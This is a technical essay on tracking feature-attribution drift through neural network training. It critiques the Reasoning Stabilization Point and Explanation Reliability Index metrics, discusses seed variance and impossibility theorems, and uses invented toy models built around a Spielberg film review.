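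Instead of using absolute scores in step 2, one can keep each word's sign and divide by the sum of the absolute scores. Dividing by the signed total is riskier, because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel out, and dividing by a total near zero makes the result enormous.

Some researchers summarise each checkpoint separately instead of comparing lists. In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues do this for image classifiers by tracking the norm of the attributions, which measures their overall size, and their entropy, which is low when a few features have most of the total. They conclude that uncertainty about the attribution values decreases during training, and that norm and entropy develop independently of how well the network generalises. In the Spielberg example, entropy rises from 1.18 to 1.35 bits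 because the scores are less concentrated at epoch 3. But it would stay at 1.18 if the two main words had exchanged scores, so entropy alone can't detect one word replacing another.

Published figures also need care, because authors rescale them in different ways. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) measure how attributions for image classifiers change when the image is altered, not when the model is trained further. They rescale Spearman correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation. Their score of 0.603 for IG on ImageNet therefore corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21. The order was only weakly preserved, although they take the score, together with a top-100 overlap of 0.060, to mean that the order is largely preserved while the top pixels move.

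Their overlap figure divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in either list, so it is lower than Krishna and colleagues' feature agreement. A value of 0.060 means that the lists shared about 11 of their top 100 pixels. The measures diverged for Grad-CAM, a method that scores coarse regions of a picture. Its ordinary Spearman correlation was about 0.93, but the two top-100 lists shared fewer than half their entries.

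### Inputs whose prediction changed

An attribution explains a particular prediction, so it should often change when the prediction does. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore compare attributions only if the classifier still chooses the same class for the altered picture. On average, 34.5% of pictures passed this filter after noise was added, but only 0.1% passed after a sideways shift. Without the filter, up to 99% of the comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions.

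Inputs whose predictions change between checkpoints are often the ones of interest when studying training, so it's better to report them separately than to discard them. Mixing them with the others can produce a misleading trend. Suppose drift is always 0.9 for inputs whose prediction changes and 0.1 for the rest. If 50 of 500 predictions change between the first two checkpoints, the average drift is 0.18. If only 5 change between the last two, it is 0.108. The average has fallen by 40% although neither group has become more stable. A similar effect is likely in most training runs, since more predictions usually change early on.

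Explaining the gold label at every checkpoint doesn't remove this effect. Confidence can also change a lot while the prediction stays the same. A classifier whose probability for "positive" rises from 0.51 to 0.99 predicts the same class both times, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their filter doesn't account for this. Recording the change in the logit difference alongside the drift would show it.

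Even among inputs with unchanged predictions, an average can hide large drift in a minority. If 25 of 500 reviews mention a director and have a drift of 1.0, while the other 475 have a drift of 0.05, the average is just under 0.10. It would be the same if every review drifted by that amount. Reporting the highest few per cent of drift values, or separate averages for groups of interest, avoids this. Dhayalkar suggests separate averages for each label as an option.

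### The Reasoning Stabilization Point

Dhayalkar uses drift to determine when a model's attributions settle. For each input x, the calculation takes the absolute score of every token, divides by their sum, and compares the result with that of the previous epoch:

dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(Ẽₜ(x), Ẽₜ₋₁(x))

Here Ẽₜ(x) is the list of normalised absolute scores after epoch t, and ρ is the Spearman correlation. The drift Dₜ is the average of dₜ(x) over all reference inputs. The first value is D₂, which compares epochs 1 and 2.

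The "Reasoning Stabilization Point" (RSP) is the earliest epoch t at which the average of w successive drifts, starting with Dₜ, is no higher than a threshold τ:

RSP = min { t : (Dₜ + … + Dₜ₊w₋₁) / w ≤ τ }, with τ = median(D₂, …, D_T)

T is the number of epochs. Dhayalkar chose the median so that the threshold would come from the run itself and need no tuning on other data.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Dhayalkar repeated each 5-epoch run with 3 random seeds. The reference inputs were the same 500 validation examples for all epochs and seeds, and the window w was 2. The method allows for IG, but the experiment used gradient×input for the gold label, so the curves may partly reflect saturation.

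The RSP was epoch 3 in every run:

| Model and task | RSP | Accuracy at the RSP (%) | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 3.0 | 90.21 | 91.21 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 3.0 | 88.08 | 88.91 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 3.0 | 91.40 | 92.09 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 3.0 | 91.16 | 91.39 |

Accuracy at epoch 3 was within one percentage point of its peak in all four settings. Four more settings, in which Dhayalkar added trigger tokens to the training data, also had an RSP of 3.0. Dhayalkar concludes that attribution patterns become stable early and that further training adds little accuracy.

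### Why the answer was always epoch 3

The results are this regular across two models and two tasks almost entirely because of how RSP is defined, so they provide little evidence about training. Five epochs give four drift values, and the threshold is their median, which is the average of the middle two. If drift falls steadily, the middle two are D₃ and D₄. The window that starts at epoch 3 contains these same two values, so its average equals the threshold. The window that starts at epoch 2 contains D₂ instead of D₄, so its average is higher, and any steadily falling curve therefore gives an RSP of 3.

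Three invented curves show what this means:

| D₂, D₃, D₄, D₅ | Threshold | Average from epoch 2 | Average from epoch 3 | RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 2 |

In the first run, attributions have nearly stopped moving by the end. In the second, they are still changing a lot, but the RSP is the same as in the first. In the third, they become less stable with every epoch, and the RSP is even earlier.

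The formula can't return "not yet stable" for a run of this length either, because at least one window always passes. The lowest of the four drifts is in either the window from epoch 2 or the one from epoch 4. If the other drift in that window is one of the middle two values, the window's average is no higher than the median. If it is the highest value, the other window contains the middle two, and its average equals the median.

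Longer training also moves the RSP. Suppose the first curve continues for four more epochs with drifts of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.045, and the RSP moves from epoch 3 to epoch 5, although the first five epochs are unchanged. With a window of two and an odd number of epochs, the RSP of a steadily falling curve is always the middle epoch of the run. The RSP is also of limited use for early stopping, an application Dhayalkar suggests, because the median isn't known until training has finished.

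An RSP of 3 means that the window starting at epoch 2 is above the threshold and the window starting at epoch 3 is not, so D₂ must be greater than D₄. In every run, therefore, attributions changed more between epochs 1 and 2 than between epochs 3 and 4, which rules out a steadily rising drift curve. The RSP doesn't show how large the drift was at epoch 3 or whether it had levelled off. Evidence for that has to come from the drift curves, which Dhayalkar plots and describes as an early drop followed by a period of low drift.

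Accuracy at epoch 3 was already close to its peak, so it may have settled at the same time as the attributions or earlier. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that attributions settle first. A fair comparison would apply the same kind of test to both curves, such as finding the epoch after which each changes by less than a stated amount.

An absolute threshold would fix the main problem. One could decide before training to count attributions as stable once drift is at most 0.10 in two successive comparisons and stays there until the end of the run. The first curve then becomes stable at epoch 4, and the other two never do. The right threshold depends on the similarity measure and on how much change matters for the intended use. One natural way to choose it would be to measure drift between runs that differ only in their random seed.

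Even with an absolute threshold, low drift may reflect the training schedule. Developers often reduce the learning rate, which scales each parameter update, towards zero by the end of a run. The parameters and attributions then barely change, even if the model would have changed further at a higher rate. Drift also tends to be lower between checkpoints that are closer together, so a threshold chosen for checkpoints one epoch apart doesn't apply to checkpoints saved every hundred steps.

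Small changes can also add up. If the share of the attribution on "Spielberg's" rises by 5 percentage points at each of ten checkpoints, each comparison with the previous checkpoint shows little change, but half of the attribution has moved by the end. Comparing each checkpoint with the final one as well would reveal this.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues propose a score that doesn't look for a single stabilisation point. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) has several versions, for different kinds of change. The one for training, ERI-M, averages the distance d between attributions at successive checkpoints and converts it into a score:

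ERI-M(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x)), where Δ(x) is the average of d(Eₖ(x), Eₖ₊₁(x)) over the checkpoints k

If the attributions never change, Δ is 0 and the score is 1. A Δ of 1 gives a score of 0.5, and larger values bring the score closer to 0.

The definition does not specify which distance to use, and the choice affects the score. The straight-line distance between the two columns for the Spielberg review is 2.27, which gives a score of 0.31. If the classifier's output were in units ten times as large, every attribution would be a tenth of its size, the distance would be 0.227, and the score would be 0.81. Cosine similarity would be 0.69 in both cases. Sengupta and colleagues recomputed their scores with three distances and found that the ranking of attribution methods stayed nearly the same, so the choice may matter less for comparing methods than for interpreting a single score.

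None of their experiments used text. The datasets were EEG recordings of brain activity, motion-sensor data for recognising activities such as walking and sitting (HAR), hourly electricity load in Norway, and the CIFAR-10 image collection. For the first three, they report these values for IG between checkpoints:

| Dataset | Model | Value for IG | Value for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Two-layer network | 0.6824 | 0.6016 |
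| HAR | Two-layer network | 0.3227 | 0.4313 |
| Norwegian load | LSTM, a network for sequences | 0.9309 | 0.4441 |

It isn't obvious whether a high value here is good or bad. The paper's main text calls the values drift and states that larger drift means lower reliability, which would make IG least stable on the Norwegian data. But SHAP's value on HAR in the same table is −0.2885, and neither a distance nor 1 / (1 + Δ) can be negative.

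The appendix shows that higher scores mean more stability. It reports the same three numbers for IG as ERI-M scores, rounded to 0.68, 0.32 and 0.93, and describes the highest as stable and the lowest as a sign that IG's ranking drifts during training. It defines ERI-M as the cosine similarity between average attributions at successive checkpoints, but also gives a formula that subtracts a normalised distance from 1. Both formulas can produce negative values. Under either one, IG was most stable on the Norwegian data and least stable on HAR. Because it is unclear which formula produced which number, these values shouldn't be compared with drift figures from other studies.

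The random scores in the last column also show that zero is the wrong reference point for this measure. On HAR, IG's attributions were less stable between checkpoints than random ones.

Sengupta and colleagues report an ERI-M of 0.9868 for IG on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, which suggests that IG's attributions hardly changed between checkpoints. These attributions mainly marked edges. If IG had found the pixels that mattered most, deleting the highest-scoring pixels step by step should have steadily lowered the classifier's output, but it didn't. The researchers conclude that an attribution can be reliable in their sense without being accurate.

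The appendix also follows a forecasting LSTM through training with 10 random seeds. Average cosine similarity between attributions at successive checkpoints was between 0.80 and 0.98 for most of the run. It varied more from seed to seed around epochs 10 to 40 and much less after epoch 50. However, validation loss was lowest between epochs 5 and 15 in every seed. The steadiest period for this model therefore came well after its best performance, which doesn't fit the idea that attributions settle first.

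Sengupta and colleagues then used ERI-M to choose among checkpoints with nearly equal validation loss. According to their table, the chosen checkpoint also had the lowest loss for six of the ten seeds, although the text gives seven. For the other seeds, its loss was at most 1 to 2% higher than the lowest. The chosen checkpoints had an average score of 0.91.

This curve compares average attributions, which can hide changes in individual inputs. Suppose one input's scores move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while another's move from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5) at both checkpoints, so the similarity is 1 even though both attributions have reversed. Averaging first makes some sense for electricity data, where the third feature might always be temperature. In text, the third word of one review is unrelated to the third word of another, so the similarity has to be computed for each input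 and then averaged.

The constant explainer, as Sengupta and colleagues call it, shows the limit of any such score most clearly. It returns the same list of scores for every input and checkpoint, without using the model. The distance between successive lists is always 0, so its ERI is a perfect 1. They tested it with the version of ERI for successive inputs in a sequence, and measured how well a simple model could predict the target from the features that each method ranked highest. The constant explainer scored 1.00 for stability, but its top-ranked features explained none of the variation in the target, whereas gradient×input scored 0.21 and its top-ranked features explained 87%.

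Sengupta and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Between checkpoints, it is necessary only if the model itself has barely changed. When a classifier starts relying on directors' names, a faithful attribution has to move, and the constant explainer's perfect score is then a sign that it failed to reflect the change.

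## Telling a change in the model from chance

The attributions for the Spielberg review drifted by 0.31 between epochs 1 and 3, measured by cosine similarity. That figure means little by itself, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the reviews and the starting values of new layers. A number called the random seed determines these choices. A drift of 0.31 is unremarkable if two runs with different seeds end up 0.6 apart on this review, but large if they end up 0.02 apart.

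Besides comparing seeds, one can compute attributions twice on the same checkpoint. IG should give identical results apart from rounding, if dropout (randomly switching off units during training) is off. Results from methods that rely on sampling vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats each sampled SHAP explanation as one draw from a distribution, even for a fixed model and input. This noise can be small compared with the differences between models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran sampled SHAP 20 times on one small network trained on breast cancer data and found that 11% of feature pairs had an unstable order, compared with 87% across 20 separately trained networks.

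Comparing neighbouring checkpoints from late in a run, when the loss has levelled off, also shows how much the scores keep changing while the model is hardly improving.

A procedure that combines all three could look like this:

1. Fix the reference inputs, the explained output and the attribution settings.
2. Compute attributions twice on one checkpoint and record the drift.
3. Train at least five runs that differ only in their seed, and save checkpoints at the same steps.
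4. At each step, measure the drift between every pair of runs, on inputs for which both make the same prediction.
5. Within each run, measure the drift between neighbouring checkpoints after the loss has levelled off. Use the same spacing as for the earlier checkpoints.
6. For any word or group of words of special interest, record the change in its score in every run.

Using the same reference inputs matters for the seed comparison too. Caraker and colleagues found that 37% of feature pairs looked unstable when each of 50 models had its own test set, compared with 23% when all the models shared one.

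The last step is there because "chance" can mean two things. If IG scores move by more than the integration error, the function that the model computes has changed, and no amount of variation between seeds makes that change unreal. But the same change may not happen in another run. Suppose two developers each train five classifiers and record how much the score of "Spielberg's" changes between epochs 1 and 3:

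| Developer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.7 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.40 | 0.43 |
| B | +1.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.18 | 1.03 |

Developers A and B would report the same rise if each had trained only their first classifier. Developer A's rise probably results from the data and the training schedule, because it occurs with every seed, while developer B's is specific to one classifier.

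### How much attributions vary between seeds

The differences between seeds can be very large in text classifiers. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the seed. They selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, which ranged from 95.0% to 95.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on their test set.

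They explained these models' predictions for two short news texts with layer-wise relevance propagation. The correlation between explanations from different models was only 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations. In one example, punctuation and conjunctions scored high in the models from two seeds, while nouns such as "government" and "European Union" scored high in the model from a third. Two texts are too few for a general estimate, but they show that explanations can differ greatly between seeds.

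Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested IG on four datasets and four pretrained models. For each combination, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the starting values of the layers added on top. They compared the 25% of tokens that IG ranked highest for each classifier, dividing the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in at least one list. The overlap averaged 56% and ranged from 35% to 82%. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%, so the classifiers agreed far more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

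Zafar and colleagues also compared each classifier with a copy whose added layers they had reset to random values. The average overlap for IG was 50%, hardly lower than between two trained classifiers, while for SHAP it fell sharply, from 65% to 29%. The IG result suggests that much of the similarity between checkpoints may have little to do with the task. However, the "untrained" copy kept the original's encoder, the main part of the network, so the two still shared most of their parameters.

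*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports a smaller effect. Different fine-tuning initialisations changed relevance scores only to a limited extent, although scores for longer sentences changed more. Researchers therefore need to measure the seed effect for the particular model, method and texts they are studying.

Attributions for image classifiers also vary with the seed. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 image classifiers from different starting values and compared their attributions for the same pictures. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio:

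SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here μ is the average attribution map over the models, σ is the vector of per-pixel standard deviations, and the bars stand for vector length. A ratio below 1 means the noise is larger than the signal. Across three network types and two datasets, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 for plain gradients and from 0.58 to 0.74 for IG. Only Grad-CAM reached a ratio above 1.

If the noise in different models is independent, the typical cosine similarity between two of them is roughly SNR² / (1 + SNR²). The IG ratios then give similarities of about 0.25 to 0.36, so changing only the seed produces a drift of about 0.64 to 0.75. Averaging over n models multiplies the ratio by about √n, or 5.5 for 30 models and 7 for 50. With an IG ratio of 0.70, two averages over 30 models each would have a similarity of about 0.94.

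When Woerl and colleagues fixed the starting values and let the other random choices vary, the ratio for gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so different starting values were not the only cause. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the causes more fully by training groups of 100 models in which only the starting values, only the data order or only the dropout varied. They compared attributions for pairs of models that predicted the same class. On tabular data, different starting values generally led to the least agreement, for IG and the other methods. On images, the three causes differed less in their effect on agreement. Fine-tuned language models usually share their pretrained starting values, so neither result carries over directly to text.

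### Training settings change the amount of drift

Developers also retrain models when their data change slightly. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) studies which training settings keep explanations stable when this happens. Meyer, Ley and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the parameters can move after fine-tuning on changed data. This limit rises with the size of the data change and falls with stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. A second limit relates the change in gradients to the change in parameters, and is lower for smoother activation functions.

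They tested these predictions on tabular data. For a model that predicts whether a country's life expectancy is above the median, they trained first on data from before 2012 and then on the full data:

| Weight decay | Change in gradients, fine-tuned | Change in gradients, retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop may come from weight decay shrinking the gradients, since the straight-line distance used here depends on their size. But stronger weight decay also improved agreement on which features ranked in the top five and on their signs, a measure that doesn't depend on the gradients' overall size. In tests on loan data, higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the original model all made explanations less stable.

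Low drift can come from strong weight decay or large batches as well as from a low learning rate, so every study needs its own seed comparison. Agreement also depends on the attribution method. On the loan data, the top-five agreement was 55% for plain gradients but 94% for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, even though the underlying models were equally different in both cases.

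### Two words that always occur together

Some variation between seeds comes from models that use different evidence equally well. Madsen and colleagues call this explanatory multiplicity and distinguish it from predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make different predictions.

In the simplest case, "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together in the reviews. Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "Steven" and 0 otherwise, let x₂ do the same for "Spielberg", and let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose one checkpoint uses only the first word and the next uses only the second:

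| Checkpoint | Weights | Output with both words | IG scores | Output without "Steven" | Output without "Spielberg" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The two checkpoints give the same output for every review in the data, so they have the same accuracy. The attribution moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a cosine drift of 1. The deletion effects have also switched, so the drift is not just noise in the attribution method. A review of a Steven Soderbergh film would get an output of 1 from the first checkpoint and 0 from the second.

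Any weights that add up to 1 fit these reviews equally well. In this linear model, ordinary gradient descent would not turn the first checkpoint into the second. The inputs are always equal, so every update changes both weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. Two seeds with different starting weights can therefore end up with very different attributions, even though the attributions settle down in each run. Weight decay gradually removes the difference and brings both weights close to ½, which may be one reason it makes explanations more stable. Networks with several layers don't follow this rule, so a switch within one run is possible.

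*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports a similar effect in a synthetic test, where duplicating one informative signal was enough to produce several different explanations. Disagreement is also common with real features, which are seldom exact copies. On a dataset for predicting credit risk, *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. For text, Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is a cause of their results, since a reviewer may use several words to praise the same film.

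### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem about rankings of features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for all models.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with the completeness of IG, which concerns the sum of the scores.

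The theorem also assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, one model has a higher attribution for the first and another has a higher attribution for the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

In the proof, a complete ranking of "Steven" and "Spielberg" has to put one word first, say "Steven". If the ranking is also stable, it puts "Steven" first for both checkpoints above. But the second checkpoint has a higher attribution for "Spielberg", so the ranking is not faithful to it. Putting "Spielberg" first causes the same problem with the first checkpoint. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

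The argument depends mainly on the assumption that models disagree, and correlation between features alone does not ensure much disagreement in practice. In the breast cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons between seeds. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a loan dataset, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs but no instability.

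Researchers can still track attributions through training under the theorem. It rules out only a single strict ranking that is faithful to every seed or checkpoint when their attribution scores order the features differently. Computing a new ranking at each checkpoint gives up stability in the theorem's sense, which is appropriate because the model may have changed. "Faithful" here means that the ranking agrees with the attribution scores, so the theorem doesn't establish whether those scores match the deletion effects.

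### What the DistilBERT tests measured

Caraker and colleagues looked for similar instability in DistilBERT. They made ten variants by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to its attention weights. For ten sentences, they scored each token by the average attention it received across all layers and heads (the parallel attention units in each layer). They then checked whether neighbouring tokens changed order from one variant to another.

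They also fine-tuned DistilBERT on 2,000 film review sentences with five seeds:

| Models compared | Neighbouring pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 randomly perturbed variants | 88% | 0.637 |
| 5 fine-tuning runs, 1 epoch | 14.5% | 0.956 |
| 5 fine-tuning runs, 3 epochs | 14.5% | 0.965 |

The paper describes the perturbed variants as a simulation of different training runs and as representing the full set of good models. It reports no evidence that the variants still perform equally well, which the second description requires. Training moves parameters in directions that reduce the loss, whereas random noise moves them in every direction. The noise was also about 20 times larger than the typical change from fine-tuning. The perturbation test therefore shows how sensitive the scores are to random noise of that size, but not how much they would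 change during training.

Perturbation doesn't reliably show which words would change order under fine-tuning. The pair "particularly" and "sharp" had a flip rate of 10% under perturbation but 60% under fine-tuning. The fine-tuning runs are the more relevant evidence, but there are only five, so a single run that disagrees puts a pair above the 10% threshold.

All three rows concern attention, not IG or SHAP. The average attention a token receives is not an attribution for any particular output, such as positive sentiment. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores don't fit their framework and call the results suggestive, not a proved extension of the theorem.

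They also trained 50 tree-based classifiers on newsgroup posts, using word frequencies as features. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of the posts, even though the mean Spearman correlation between runs was 0.905. As in the Spielberg review, the top word can change even when the rank correlation is high.

### Averages, groups and ties

Averaging attributions over seeds reduces noise but changes what the scores explain. Because IG is linear in the model, the average of several models' attributions is the attribution for their average output. For the two checkpoints above, it is (½, ½). This is correct for an ensemble that averages their outputs, since deleting either word lowers its output by ½, but wrong for both checkpoints, each of which relies entirely on one word. An average over seeds can show what a training procedure tends to produce, but it should not replace the attributions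 of the checkpoint a developer plans to use. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the spread along with any average, for instance how often each feature appears in the top k.

Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models needed to keep the order of two features the same in about 95% of cases:

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If σ is three times Δ, 25 models are enough, but no number of models is enough if Δ is zero. The least stable pair of features in the breast cancer data changed order in 45% of cases for single models and 30% for averages of 25. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but the pool contained only 50 models, so those averages were presumably all the same.

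Averaging over checkpoints requires no extra runs. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) found that the selected features varied considerably between epochs, and that combining scores across epochs and good models made the important ones easier to find. But averaging over the whole run would hide any change in the model during training. To detect such a change, one can average a few neighbouring checkpoints early in training and a few late in training, then compare the two averages.

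Grouping deals with correlated words more directly. The combined score of "Steven Spielberg" stays at 1 across both checkpoints and matches the drop in output from deleting the whole name. The separate scores are also worth keeping because they show that the model has switched words.

Attributions can also be more stable when they are assigned to sentences rather than tokens. In one comparison in *More Than Words* (2021), two classifiers with different initialisations had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. Such figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which is 25% for a four-sentence text, where the top quarter is a single sentence. For RoBERTa, however, token attributions were more stable than sentence attributions on film reviews and medical texts.

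When two words' scores remain too close to separate, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a tie. Their test divides the average difference between the scores by its standard error, σ/√M, and treats the order as unstable if the result is below 1.96. That threshold is too lenient with only five runs, for which the usual t-test would require 2.78. Such a tie describes the training procedure, so at a single checkpoint "Steven" may still score 1 and "Spielberg" 0. Deleting each word in turn can show whether that checkpoint really relies on them so differently.

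## Why stable attributions and causal reliance can come apart

Even if a developer takes all these precautions and finds the same IG scores at every checkpoint, with every seed, the model's reliance on the words may still have changed. A change in the scores doesn't prove a change in reliance either. Two small invented models show both points.

Both models use the same inputs as before, x₁ for "Steven" and x₂ for "Spielberg". The baseline is (0, 0), and the review being explained contains both words, so its input is (1, 1).

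### The scores stay the same while reliance changes

Early in training, either word is enough for this model. Its output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if at least one of the words is present. By the end, the model needs the full name, and its output is x₁x₂. In between it mixes the two rules, with a weight λ that rises from 0 to 1:

F(x₁, x₂) = (1 − λ)(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + λx₁x₂

The output is (1 − λ) + λ = 1 when both words are present and 1 − λ when only one is, so deleting one word lowers the output by λ.

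For IG, the slope with respect to x₁ is:

∂F/∂x₁ = (1 − λ)(1 − x₂) + λx₂

On the straight path from baseline to input, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so the slope is (1 − λ)(1 − α) + λα. As α goes from 0 to 1, α and 1 − α both average ½, so the average slope is (1 − λ)/2 + λ/2 = ½ for every λ. The formula is symmetric in the two words, so "Spielberg" also scores ½.

| λ | IG scores | Output with both words | Output with one word | Effect of deleting one word |
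|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (½, ½) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (½, ½) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attribution drift is zero by any measure, while the effect of deleting a word goes from zero to the whole output. If the two words always occur together in the data, accuracy doesn't change either.

Any other complete method that treats the two words alike has the same problem, because the scores must add up to 1 at every checkpoint, so each word gets ½. SHAP, for example, averages the effect of adding a word over all possible orders. Adding "Steven" first raises the output by 1 − λ, and adding it second raises it by λ, which averages to ½. Gradient×input, which isn't complete, gets this model exactly right because the slope at (1, 1) is λ.

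The combined score of 1 still matches the effect of deleting the whole name, but the scores can't show whether the model needs both words or whether either one is enough.

### The scores change while reliance stays the same

Suppose a different model starts with the output ½x₁ + ½x₂, and further training adds a term:

G(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 3x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The added term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so it doesn't change the output for any combination of present and absent words. The output is still 0 with neither word, ½ with one and 1 with both. Deleting either word or both therefore has the same effect as before.

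Before the change, both slopes are ½ everywhere and the IG scores are (½, ½). Afterwards, the slopes along the path are:

∂G/∂x₁ = ½ + 3α(1 − 2α) = ½ + 3α − 6α²

∂G/∂x₂ = ½ + 3α(1 − α) = ½ + 3α − 3α²

The average of α is ½ and the average of α² is ⅓. The score of "Steven" is therefore ½ + 3/2 − 2 = 0, and the score of "Spielberg" is ½ + 3/2 − 1 = 1.

The scores changed because the path runs through points like (½, ½). These points match no review, but the output there has risen from 0.5 to 0.875. If the coefficient is c instead of 3, the scores are (½ − c/6, ½ + c/6). At c = 6, "Steven" gets a score of −½, as if it counted against the review, and completeness still holds.

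Here is how four measures behave on the two models:

| Measure for "Steven" | Reliance rises from 0 to 1 | Reliance stays at ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect | 0 → 1 | ½ → ½ |
| IG | ½ → ½ | ½ → 0 |
| SHAP with the same baseline | ½ → ½ | ½ → ½ |
| Gradient×input | 0 → 1 | ½ → −2.5 |

SHAP correctly measures the unchanged reliance because it only runs the model on combinations of present and absent words. Gradient×input does very badly in this case, so its success on the other model is no reason to trust it in general.

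These models prove that such cases are possible but don't establish how common they are. The conditions for them exist in text models, because ordinary training computes the loss only at the embeddings of actual tokens and doesn't directly constrain the output at points between them. The large gradients that Liu and colleagues found near a zero baseline suggest that real language models can behave quite differently at those points.

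### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general limit on using attributions alone to answer yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Any rule for answering has a sensitivity, the rate at which it answers "yes" when that is correct, and a specificity, the rate at which it answers "no" when that is correct. Guessing "yes" with probability p gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for complete and linear attribution methods, which include IG and SHAP, no rule can guarantee a higher sum on questions of this kind.

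It needs these assumptions:

- The features are continuous, or have more than a few possible values.
- The question is about the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave one way inside the neighbourhood and another way outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this easy for neural networks to satisfy.

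The one-feature case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and we want to know whether the output rises or falls between 0.9 and 1.1. Take one model that rises through this interval and another that falls through it, both with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Between 0 and 0.9, each model can follow any path that connects f(0) to its values in the interval. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models, so a rule that uses only the attribution must output "rising" with the same probability for both. With more features, one can build the model as a sum of one-feature functions. IG and SHAP score each function separately, so the same argument applies to every feature.

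The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a rule might still do well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, and in their experiments, inferences from attributions were about as accurate as guessing.

The theorem doesn't directly cover deletion, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values. The model whose reliance rises from 0 to 1 covers that case. Its IG scores are (½, ½) at both λ = 0 and λ = 1, so using them to tell the two apart is no better than guessing.

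The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of a method that is both complete and linear, as IG is. Some later papers misstate it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Questions that remain answerable

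The theorem doesn't rule out using attributions to answer many questions. For example, the attributions from a complete method sum exactly to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can answer questions about local behaviour that IG fails to answer.

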